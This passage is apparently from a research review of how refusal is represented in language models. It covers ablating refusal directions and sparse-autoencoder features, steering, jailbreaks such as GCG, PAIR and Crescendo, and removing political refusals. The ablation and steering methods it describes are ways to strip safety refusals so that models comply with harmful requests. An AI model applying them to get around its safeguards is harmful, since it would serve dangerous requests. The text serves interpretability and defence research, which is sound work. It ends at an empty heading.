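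Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, independently reran cone training on four Qwen models and also found modest gains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful compliance was 67% with one direction and 72% with either three or five, each figure uncertain by about 5 points. In Qwen 3 4B, it rose from 52% to 56%. A different search method gained much more from extra directions in some of these models, so the small gains may partly reflect how well the cone training worked. Ablating random directions did not reduce refusal in most of the models, but in the smallest, Qwen 3 1.7B, it raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45%, so simply disturbing that model could explain a good part of any effect there.

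### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

The basis directions of a cone are perpendicular, which might suggest that each one controls a separate mechanism. At a single layer, removing one does leave the others alone. If r and v are perpendicular, then rᵀv = 0, and ablating v (scaled to length 1) gives

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx.

But later layers compute new values from the edited activation. Suppose an activation is (3,1), and the next layer adds twice the first number to the second, giving (3,7). If someone ablates the first axis beforehand, the activation is (0,1), and the layer's output is also (0,1). Ablating the first axis therefore changes the second number in the output from 7 to 1, even though the axes are perpendicular.

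Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each one and measured the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations on harmful prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when an activation points exactly along a direction and 0 when it is perpendicular. Ablating the trained direction reduced similarity to the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction likewise reduced similarity to the trained direction.

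They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. To find such pairs, they added a loss term that penalizes any change in these similarities. They applied it only to the first 90% of layers, because constraining the last layers restricted the model's output too much.

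Training found several directions that were each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found earlier. Ablating any one of them suppressed refusal much more than ablating a random vector did, though the effect shrank with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together increased harmful compliance further, and ablating four or more increased it beyond what difference-in-means achieved. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is the experiment's best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, because removing the same signal repeatedly should soon stop increasing compliance.

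### What a working direction shows about the model

Training finds directions that change the output, but the model may not normally use them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though any other value would be doubled and added to the output. The third also copies the input, and it alone determines the output.

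With an input of 1, the hidden activation is (1,0,1) and the output is 2×0 + 1 = 1. Ablating the direction (1,1,0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit, changes the activation to (0.5,−0.5,1) and the output to 2×(−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output disappears because the ablation switches on the second unit, which is normally silent, and that unit cancels the real signal from the third. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the ablated direction carries the signal. The paper makes the point by copying a component from one input to another, but the arithmetic is much the same for ablation.

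A search that rewards effects on the output might find such pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses one warning sign, which is that copying a single direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. In one example, copying a single direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while copying the layer's entire output gave −8% on the same scale. This check misses the problem in the three-unit network, where the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as replacing everything. The original researchers argued that directions in the residual stream, where refusal experiments usually intervene, are less prone to this illusion than directions inside an MLP.

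Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed the worry by testing whether any input can affect their first independent direction. They trained strings of text that weakened the direction in the activations when attached to harmful prompts. With the strings attached, the model gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when the direction was ablated. This shows that text can affect the direction. However, they also trained the strings to make the model agree to the request, so the weakened direction may not have caused all of the successes. The optimized strings are also very different from ordinary prompts.

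There is a more general reason why success can't single out one direction. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show mathematically that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, so no test of the output can tell them apart. They also tested five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector usually made a negligible difference. In one case, two vectors from different extraction methods produced similar sentiment scores even though they pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity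 −0.54). However, similar scores could also mean that neither vector did much. The tests didn't include refusal, but the mathematical argument applies to steering in general.

### Many directions and one control

A single direction could still mainly control refusal even if many directions are effective, because each may work by changing the signal along that one. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction u, which is an equal mix of five perpendicular directions. Each of the five then has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to u. Adding one of them also adds 0.45 times as much of u, so any of the five could induce refusal if added in a large enough amount. Ablating one would remove only a fifth of the signal along u. This simple picture fits one result from Wollschläger and colleagues, who found that in the Qwen 2.5 models, nearly all the directions in large cones could induce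 refusal, but many were worse at suppressing it.

It fits the independent directions less well, because ablating them suppresses some refusals without weakening the difference-in-means direction in most of the network. They may still act on a shared control in the last layers, where the independence requirement no longer applies, or on a dominant direction that difference-in-means only approximates.

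Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found that several directions controlled refusal, partly by changing the signal along one dominant direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, and studied how its activations had changed. Removing the dominant direction eliminated the model's newly trained ability to refuse. Smaller perpendicular directions responded to features of the wording. One was active for words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and tended to lower the dominant signal. When Pan and colleagues removed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one untouched, the dominant signal shifted and refusal fell. The analysis covers only what the extra training changed, so it may miss anything the model had learned before.

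*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how many directions one has to control. It steers and ablates one, two, three or five directions at a time, and counts a response as a success only if it is coherent. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction was enough to induce refusal of harmless requests and suppress refusal of harmful ones, and more directions added little. Ablating three or five in the Qwen model began to damage coherence. Different extraction methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well, so the direction that works is not unique. The result covers only safety refusals, since even five directions failed to control refusals when the model had been instructed to decline everything.

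The first direction also stands out in other measurements. In Winninger's experiments with a different search method, leaving out the first direction made ablation much less effective, and the third and later ones hardly induced refusal in Qwen 3 8B. *Minionese* (2026) fitted cones to stored activations from prompts in many languages. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts narrowed steeply after the first basis direction, and in three-dimensional cones the worst direction barely separated them in any of three models. This measures how well the directions separate prompts, not how well they control refusal, so it supports the other results only indirectly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering along geometrically distinct directions likewise moved models along one shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

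Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes refusal's heavy dependence on one direction to the repetitive openings of refusals in training data. When a model learns to begin a reply with a given token, training pushes its final activations towards the vector for that token. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", these pushes have a large part in common. Labunets measures this with stable rank, roughly the number of directions over which the pushes are spread. For the target tokens, stable rank equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In experiments on a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations, and ablating the difference-in-means direction suppressed refusal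 less. If the same holds in larger models, one direction dominates partly because of how developers write refusals, and its dominance could vary from one model to another.

Whether removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal seems to vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal passes through a bottleneck of 8 to 15 dimensions. In an OLMo model, removing one direction still suppressed refusal, although dozens of attention heads contributed to that direction and no single head accounted for it. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, no single direction was enough because refusal was spread across the reasoning.

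## Eleven kinds of refusal and what removing one direction does to each

Arditi and colleagues tested only harmful topics, so they could not tell whether their edit preserved refusals for other reasons, such as a missing tool or a vague request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal in the chat models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

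### The eleven prompt sets

Joad and colleagues took eleven sets of requests from four public datasets. Seven sets concern content policy: general harmful requests from WildGuardMix; hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice from SorryBench; requests with safety concerns from CoCoNot; and a set from XSTest. The other four sets, all from CoCoNot, contain requests a model might decline for other reasons. Unsupported requests ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording when it can't process audio. Humanizing requests treat it as a person with a body or a past. Incomplete requests leave out information it needs, and indeterminate requests have no definite answer.

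For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They label the XSTest set "over-refusal", but the prompts to decline are XSTest's unsafe ones, and the harmless prompts are their look-alikes. The resulting direction therefore separates dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous, and doesn't represent over-refusal itself.

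### Four pools of prompts

To measure the effects of steering, Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts in four pools of 50: harmful prompts that the unmodified model refuses, harmful prompts it answers, harmless prompts it refuses, and harmless prompts it answers. The model therefore starts out right half the time, and a change can make it better or worse on either type of prompt. The refusal rate is the share of the 100 harmful prompts that the model refuses. The over-refusal rate is the share of the 100 harmless prompts that it refuses. Accuracy combines the two:

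accuracy = (harmful prompts refused + harmless prompts answered) / 200.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. After one change it refuses 90 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, and after another it refuses 90 harmful prompts and 85 harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmful prompts is 90% in both cases. But accuracy, which counts both harmful prompts refused and harmless prompts answered, is (90 + 80)/200 = 85% after the first change and (90 + 15)/200 = 52.5% after the second, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

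The pool of refused harmless requests is small for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5, and found that they consistently refused at most 2.8% of XSTest prompts. The rates were higher, at 15% to 45%, on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals.

Joad and colleagues labeled refusals with a classifier called WildGuard and checked it against their own labels for responses to the 450 XSTest prompts. Where the three human annotators agreed, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The annotators tended to disagree about responses that were only partly helpful. In one case, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and WildGuard labeled this a refusal. Such cases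 matter most for incomplete requests, where a clarifying question is usually the best reply.

### Different directions with similar effects

The directions for different kinds of refusal are distinct. In Gemma, directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had an average cosine similarity above 0.95, while directions for different kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and crimes were close, at 0.92. The XSTest and incomplete-request directions were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. The directions fell into two clusters, one for the seven content-policy sets and one for the other four.

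A similarity of 0.5 is still a large overlap, because two random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because the harmless prompts in ten of the eleven sets came from the same pool. Subtracting nearly the same average each time gives the resulting directions a shared component.

When Joad and colleagues steered with these directions, the effects were much more alike than the geometry would suggest. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, so accuracy fell back to about 50%. At a tenth of that strength, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts but only 20% to 29% of harmless ones. Between these strengths, the two rates rose together along similar curves, although the content-policy directions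 saturated sooner. The other models showed some exceptions, such as the incomplete-request direction in Qwen, which left both rates near 50% even at the highest strength.

The low-strength results are hard to interpret, although they look very selective. Over-refusal appears to fall from 50% to about 22%, but adding a refusal direction should not lower it. The pools may not match what the unmodified models did. In one set of Llama results, for example, over-refusal is 26% without steering, although the design of the pools implies 50%.

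The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reasons given for refusing. When the experimenters steered Gemma along the humanizing direction, all 25 refusals they checked cited the model's own limitations. With the incomplete-request direction, 76% treated the request as unclear, even though the requests were harmful and clear. The reasons in Llama's refusals were more mixed.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect against a random control. They gave Gemma 2 9B questions about itself that it already declined to answer, such as requests for its system prompt. Adding a harmful-content direction raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions of the same size resulted in 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its responses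 now referred to danger rather than to its being a language model. The test used only ten prompts, but all ten showed the effect.

### What ablation removes

Joad and colleagues also tested selectivity by ablating a single direction derived from safety prompts. They then gave the models 47 prompts of each kind, all of which Gemma had refused before the ablation. After the ablation, Gemma refused none of the prompts about crimes, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and at most 15% of the prompts in each of the other content-policy sets. It still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% each of the humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported ones. With 47 prompts of each kind, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

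Gemma had refused every non-safety prompt before ablation, and ablation removed 55% to 66% of those refusals. Joad and colleagues' description of the non-safety refusals as "largely intact" is therefore too generous, although ablation affected safety refusals more strongly. Llama and Qwen refused between 11% and 49% of the non-safety prompts after ablation, but these figures are less informative because the experimenters chose the prompts by what Gemma refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before ablation.

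A second test compared several directions on a common pool of prompts, none of them used to build the directions. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared. "WildGuardMix" is a direction built from 32 selected harmful prompts and 32 harmless ones in the dataset of that name. "Mixed" is the average of five directions built from all eleven kinds of refusal, using short questions that the model refused clearly.

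| Model | Direction | Content-policy refusals removed | Other refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuardMix | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mixed | 96.2% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuardMix | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixed | 72.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 7B | WildGuardMix | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 7B | Mixed | 56.6% | 40.3% |

In Gemma, ablating the WildGuardMix direction removed 75.8% of all refusals in the pool. An edit that removed 75.8% of each kind of refusal would give the same total, so the overall figure can't show whether an edit is selective. The results for each kind show that ablation was fairly selective in Gemma and much less so in Qwen. The Llama prompts came from a pool that a Qwen model had refused, so Llama may never have refused some of the prompts counted as lost refusals.

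Mixing prompts from different kinds of refusal can produce a direction that works well, but the choice of prompts within each kind seems to matter at least as much. Joad and colleagues conclude that a direction from mixed prompts suppresses refusal broadly, citing totals of 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen, but their detailed results support a weaker claim. The Gemma and Llama figures match the best of the five mixed directions, and the Qwen figure matches the WildGuardMix direction, which isn't mixed. When they took a few prompts of each kind in turn, without selecting for clear refusals, the average was 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen.

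Removing any one of the eleven directions eliminated at most about 14% of refusals in Gemma, even though adding any one of them could induce refusal almost everywhere. This would happen if each direction only partly overlapped with one shared control, as in the earlier example of five directions.

However, the failures of the separate directions may be weak evidence about the kinds of refusal. The ordinary WildGuardMix direction removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while the one from selected prompts in the same dataset removed 75.8%. Joad and colleagues also used a fixed layer and token position for each model, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched through many candidates to find one that worked.

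### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why distinct directions have similar effects. They propose that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that each kind adds its own features for a particular style or subject. Steering along any of the directions would then activate the core and produce a refusal, while the additional features would affect the wording.

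Each kind of refusal in Gemma has a list of the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose firing best separated refused from answered prompts. Between 878 and 893 of these features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. Lists this long can exaggerate how much the kinds of refusal have in common. Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 features are active on an average token in one of Gemma's autoencoders, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that seldom fire or barely distinguish refused from answered prompts.

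The shared features are also hard to interpret. A language model labeled one of them "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the datasets, but "Unsupported modality request" when given only requests beyond a model's abilities. The feature may represent something these examples have in common, or it may respond to unrelated things.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues provide better evidence for a shared component because they matched the topics of their prompts. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. One prompt in a group might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's number, which it shouldn't give. The other two are similar requests that it can answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79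 at the layer where they were most similar.

Son and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate refused from answered prompts. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Guessing would give 50%. The component specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the network and emerged in the last layers. On this evidence, ablating a safety direction is likely to weaken knowledge refusals too. Gemma's losses fit this prediction, but Son and colleagues did not test it.

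Khindkar and Povarova found that removing a set of features can be more selective. They zeroed 250 features associated with harmful content in Gemma, which lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Zeroing 250 features associated with self-reference lowered those refusals to 35% and left harmful ones at 95%. Zeroing random features had no effect. They also trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of prompt without using harmless prompts as a common reference, and it did so perfectly. This suggests that at least these two kinds differ for reasons other than the choice of harmless prompts.

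But each kind of refusal had only 10 to 20 test prompts. The refusal rate also overstates the second effect, because after the edit Gemma mostly replaced formal refusals with polite deflections, and a judge found little change in how much it disclosed. The separation was also weaker in a late layer, where zeroing the harmful-content features made the model more compliant with questions about itself.

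### What one token position can show

Joad and colleagues computed all their directions from activations at one token position, just before the reply. An activation there might reflect that the request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judges the instruction harmful.

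The four pools can be used to check whether a difference-in-means direction captures harm or refusal. The usual direction comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, which differ in both. Joad and colleagues also compared refused with answered harmless prompts, which removes most of the difference in harm. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. The direction from comparing refused with answered harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.47 with the usual one.

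If the usual direction mainly represented the decision to refuse, all three should be much closer together. The direction for refused harmless prompts was less stable across samples, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the usual direction appears to carry much information about harm. Ablating it may partly remove the signal that a request is dangerous, which would explain why refusals for other reasons survive better. If so, the surviving refusals are weaker evidence that the models have separate mechanisms for declining.

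Joad and colleagues varied the layer at which they added the feature-based directions and how often they added them during the reply, and the curves kept much the same shape. But they identified the features from only one token position, so they could have missed mechanisms that act earlier in the prompt or while the model is writing.

### Political refusals and harmful requests

Politically sensitive questions are a more practical test of selectivity, because someone may want a model to answer them but still refuse harmful requests. Models developed in China refuse these questions much more often than other models, according to earlier research cited in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026).

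What counts as a political refusal varies between experiments. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals, not softer censorship such as selective omission. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, showed that this can miss a lot of censorship in Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers. The 7B version explicitly refused 32% of politically sensitive prompts and 23% of harmful ones. It also skipped its reasoning on 75% of the sensitive prompts, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. In more than half of these cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase, and such replies often followed the Chinese government's position.

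Cyberey and Evans found a direction that controlled whether the model skipped its reasoning. Subtracting it made the model more likely to start reasoning, and in their examples the model then discussed topics it had avoided. This suggests that some political censorship uses a different mechanism from ordinary refusal.

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) measured refusals before and after steering on 340 questions about Chinese politics and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their judge also counted deflection and state-aligned narratives as refusals. They built their directions from political questions that the model refused and a wide range of prompts that it answered, including mathematics, code and conversation.

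| Qwen3-Next model | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused | Engineering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% | 76.9% → 67.7% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% | 66.8% → 66.2% |
| 4B, standard | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% | 61.6% → 61.2% |

In the 80B model, steering removed most political refusals without any measured loss of safety refusals. The model's score on the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, fell by 9 points, but its arithmetic barely changed. The 4B models kept stable engineering scores but lost many of their safety refusals. Testing only general ability would therefore have made steering look most selective in the models where it removed the most safety refusals.

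The method that worked best adjusts the difference in means for the ordinary variation among answered prompts:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the difference between the means, Σ describes how activations vary across answered prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose Δ = (3,4) and answered prompts have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Ignoring λ, the result is (3/1, 4/4) = (3,1), so the second axis counts for less because answered prompts vary more along it. The method also gives more weight to prompts with clearer refusals or answers.

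The result for the 80B model is the best of eight combinations of method and training prompts. With the other seven, the model still refused 81% to 92% of harmful requests. Plain difference-in-means on the same varied prompts left political refusals at 59% and safety refusals at 92%. So political and safety refusals can be separated in this model, but only some directions separate them well.

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal more distinctly. That is plausible, but they compared one large model with two small ones, and the large one also has a different architecture. Their refusal tests covered only politics and harmful requests, so the effect on unanswerable or unsupported requests is unknown.

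They also steered the 80B model in the opposite direction, to make it refuse political questions from around the world. The refusal rate rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. Pushing the rate towards 100% made the model refuse most ordinary prompts too, much as strong steering did in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

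## Choosing sparse features and predicting their side effects

A sparse autoencoder can break activations into tens of thousands of features, so experimenters who want to change refusal must choose which ones to edit. Khindkar and Povarova got fairly selective results in Gemma by zeroing two sets of 250 features, but other choices of features have done much more damage. Researchers have compared several ways to rank features and, more recently, tried to predict a feature's side effects before steering with it.

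### Why an active feature may not control refusal

The simplest way to find candidate features is to see which ones are active while a model refuses. However, some of these represent the topic or style of the reply rather than refusal. A feature influences the output only if later layers use its direction, and its activation strength doesn't show whether they do.

A feature can be strongly active during refusals without causing them. Suppose that two features, f₁ and f₂, have strengths of 8 and 2 during refusals and are otherwise inactive. If later layers compute a refusal score of 0 × f₁ + 3 × f₂, setting f₁ to zero doesn't change the score, while setting f₂ to zero lowers it from 6 to 0. Choosing features by their activity can also miss ones that matter, because a feature that is inactive during ordinary refusals may become active once an experimenter suppresses others.

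O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that only some active features controlled refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They looked at a single refusal, of a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two of its tokens. They then amplified these candidates and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Of the features they show, only five increased refusal. Amplifying one feature from the Molotov refusal made the model bring up Western philosophy in answers to unrelated questions.

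### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues wanted the model to refuse more harmful requests without retraining it. They chose the feature that increased refusal most consistently and clamped it to 10 or 12, around the point where replies usually began to change. One of their tests used Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Measure | Original | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
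|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Crescendo jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The model became harder to jailbreak, but at a strength of 12 it refused most harmless WildGuard prompts and solved fewer than half as many arithmetic problems as before. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower benchmark scores. MMLU scores fell in every category, including mathematics, and the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. A simple system prompt about safety did better on some measures. It lowered Crescendo's success rate to 29.4% and left MMLU at 68.0%. However, it raised refusals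 of harmless XSTest prompts to 55.2%, compared with 45.6% for the stronger clamp.

To find out whether the damage was specific to refusal, they also amplified the philosophy feature. Benchmark scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

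O'Brien and colleagues did not identify the mechanism, but the clamping formula may explain it. On an arithmetic problem, a refusal feature's normal strength should be near zero, so clamping it at 12 adds almost 12 times the feature's direction to the activation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky, which would leave most harmless prompts unaffected.

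Smaller clamps did much less damage. A side experiment tested them against GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of text to a harmful prompt. Clamping two refusal features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell only to 65.8% and GSM8K rose slightly. Weak steering did little against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping the main feature to 4 lowered PAIR's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%, and getting it down to 10% required clamping the feature to 12.

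The main trade-off also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where amplifying a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered the GSM8K score from 79% to 61%.

### Three ways to rank features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ranking features for suppressing refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first method, activation difference, ranks features by how much more active they are on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The second ranks them by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and the difference-in-means refusal direction. The third ranks them by their estimated causal effect on the first token of the reply.

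For the causal estimate, let m be the probability of a compliant first token minus the probability of a refusing one. The estimated effect of a feature is approximately

(∂m/∂f) × (f_ablated − f_normal),

where f_normal is the feature's strength on a harmful prompt and f_ablated is its strength on the same prompt with the refusal direction removed. The derivative ∂m/∂f is the change in m for each unit of change in the feature. Suppose a feature falls from 6 to 1, and m rises by 0.04 for each unit it falls. The estimated effect is −0.04 × (1 − 6) = 0.2. Another feature might fall from 20 to 0, but if m doesn't depend on it, its estimated effect is zero. This avoids the mistake in the example with two features, where the more active one had no influence.

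The estimate is also limited because it considers only the first token. In Gemma, the features it ranked highest often concerned creativity or programming syntax. Yeo and colleagues therefore first kept the features at each layer that were most similar to the refusal direction, then ranked those by estimated effect and took the top 20.

They multiplied the selected features by a negative number while the models answered 300 harmful prompts from three benchmarks. The combined ranking suppressed refusal effectively in both models. Similarity alone worked in Llama but failed in Gemma, and estimated effect alone generally did poorly. The side effects also differed, as these accuracy scores show:

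| Ranking method | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, ARC | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.2% | 73.7% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Activation difference | 23.2% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| Similarity | 57.6% | 72.1% | 84.3% | 77.8% |
| Estimated effect | 60.0% | 73.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Similarity, then estimated effect | 60.1% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 77.6% |

Choosing features by activation difference lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 39 points. It also raised perplexity on Gemma's replies to ordinary requests from about 1.3 to 2.8, compared with about 1.4 under the combined ranking. Choosing features by estimated effect alone did the least damage in three of the four columns, but it also suppressed refusal less, so its small side effects aren't good evidence of selectivity. In Llama, the combined ranking reduced the ARC score the most.

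Yeo and colleagues used each test prompt to choose the features for that prompt. Their comparison therefore shows which ranking finds features that matter for a known prompt, and a fixed set chosen in advance might do worse. All the rankings also depend on what the autoencoder has learned. Gemma's autoencoders were trained on the version of the model without chat training, and the refusal direction rebuilt from them had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. Training the autoencoders further on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98.

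### Features for harm and features for refusal

Yeo and colleagues also ranked features separately for seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. Editing these shared features suppressed refusal more than editing the features specific to a category, even on prompts from that category.

They then tested whether the specific features work by activating the shared ones. Scaling the specific features negatively lowered the shared features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. As a control, they scaled a random set of features 100 times as large in the same way, and the shared features' activity fell by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as most refusals do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. The specific features therefore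 seem to represent kinds of harm, and the shared ones something closer to the decision to refuse. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harm and refusal.

The shared features also vary as expected when nobody edits them. When disguising a harmful request got Gemma to comply, the features were 73% less active than for the blunt version. When the disguise failed, they were only 18% less active.

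### Steering with a random feature

Yeo and colleagues did not include that experiment's random control in their main comparison of ranking methods. A result from 2026 shows why this matters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* tried to increase refusal in Qwen3 1.7B and 4B by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations. In the 4B model, a feature selected for this purpose raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 95.0% and refusals of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%.

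When the experimenters added the direction of a random feature instead, refusals of the unsafe XSTest prompts fell to 2.3%. On a mixture of other harmful prompts, refusals fell from 76.0% to 1.2% in the 4B model and from 41.7% to 0.3% in the 1.7B model. The models had refused fewer than 5% of the safe prompts to begin with, so refusal could fall substantially only on the unsafe ones, though the experimenters describe a collapse on both.

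The experimenters counted refusals by looking for stock phrases and did not check whether the replies made sense, so it is unclear whether the random feature made the models comply with harmful requests or write nonsense. Nonsense is a serious possibility because of what happened with the selected feature, which promotes refusal. As the experimenters increased its strength, refusals of unsafe prompts rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, which they attribute to excessive disturbance of the model.

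If steering with a feature makes refusals disappear, an experimenter can't attribute the result to that feature without a random control. Checking that the replies are coherent and harmful rules out nonsense, but another disturbance of the same size might have worked as well. The problem is less serious for experiments that increase refusal, such as O'Brien and colleagues' work on Phi-3 Mini, because a disturbance like the one in Qwen would have lowered the refusal rate. Yeo and colleagues partly address the problem. Their judge was designed to reject incoherent replies, and some of their rankings worked poorly, so not every set of 20 features would work. But they don't show how much harmful compliance 20 random features would produce.

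A random control also has to match the type of edit. Khindkar and Povarova found that zeroing random features had no effect on refusal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen result, because random features are usually inactive, and zeroing an inactive feature or multiplying it by a negative number changes nothing, while adding its direction always changes the activation. A fair control for zeroing would use random features that are about as active as the selected ones, and one for steering would add random directions of the same length. Repeating the Qwen experiment with many random features would show how typical the collapse is.

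### Effect stability and collateral spread

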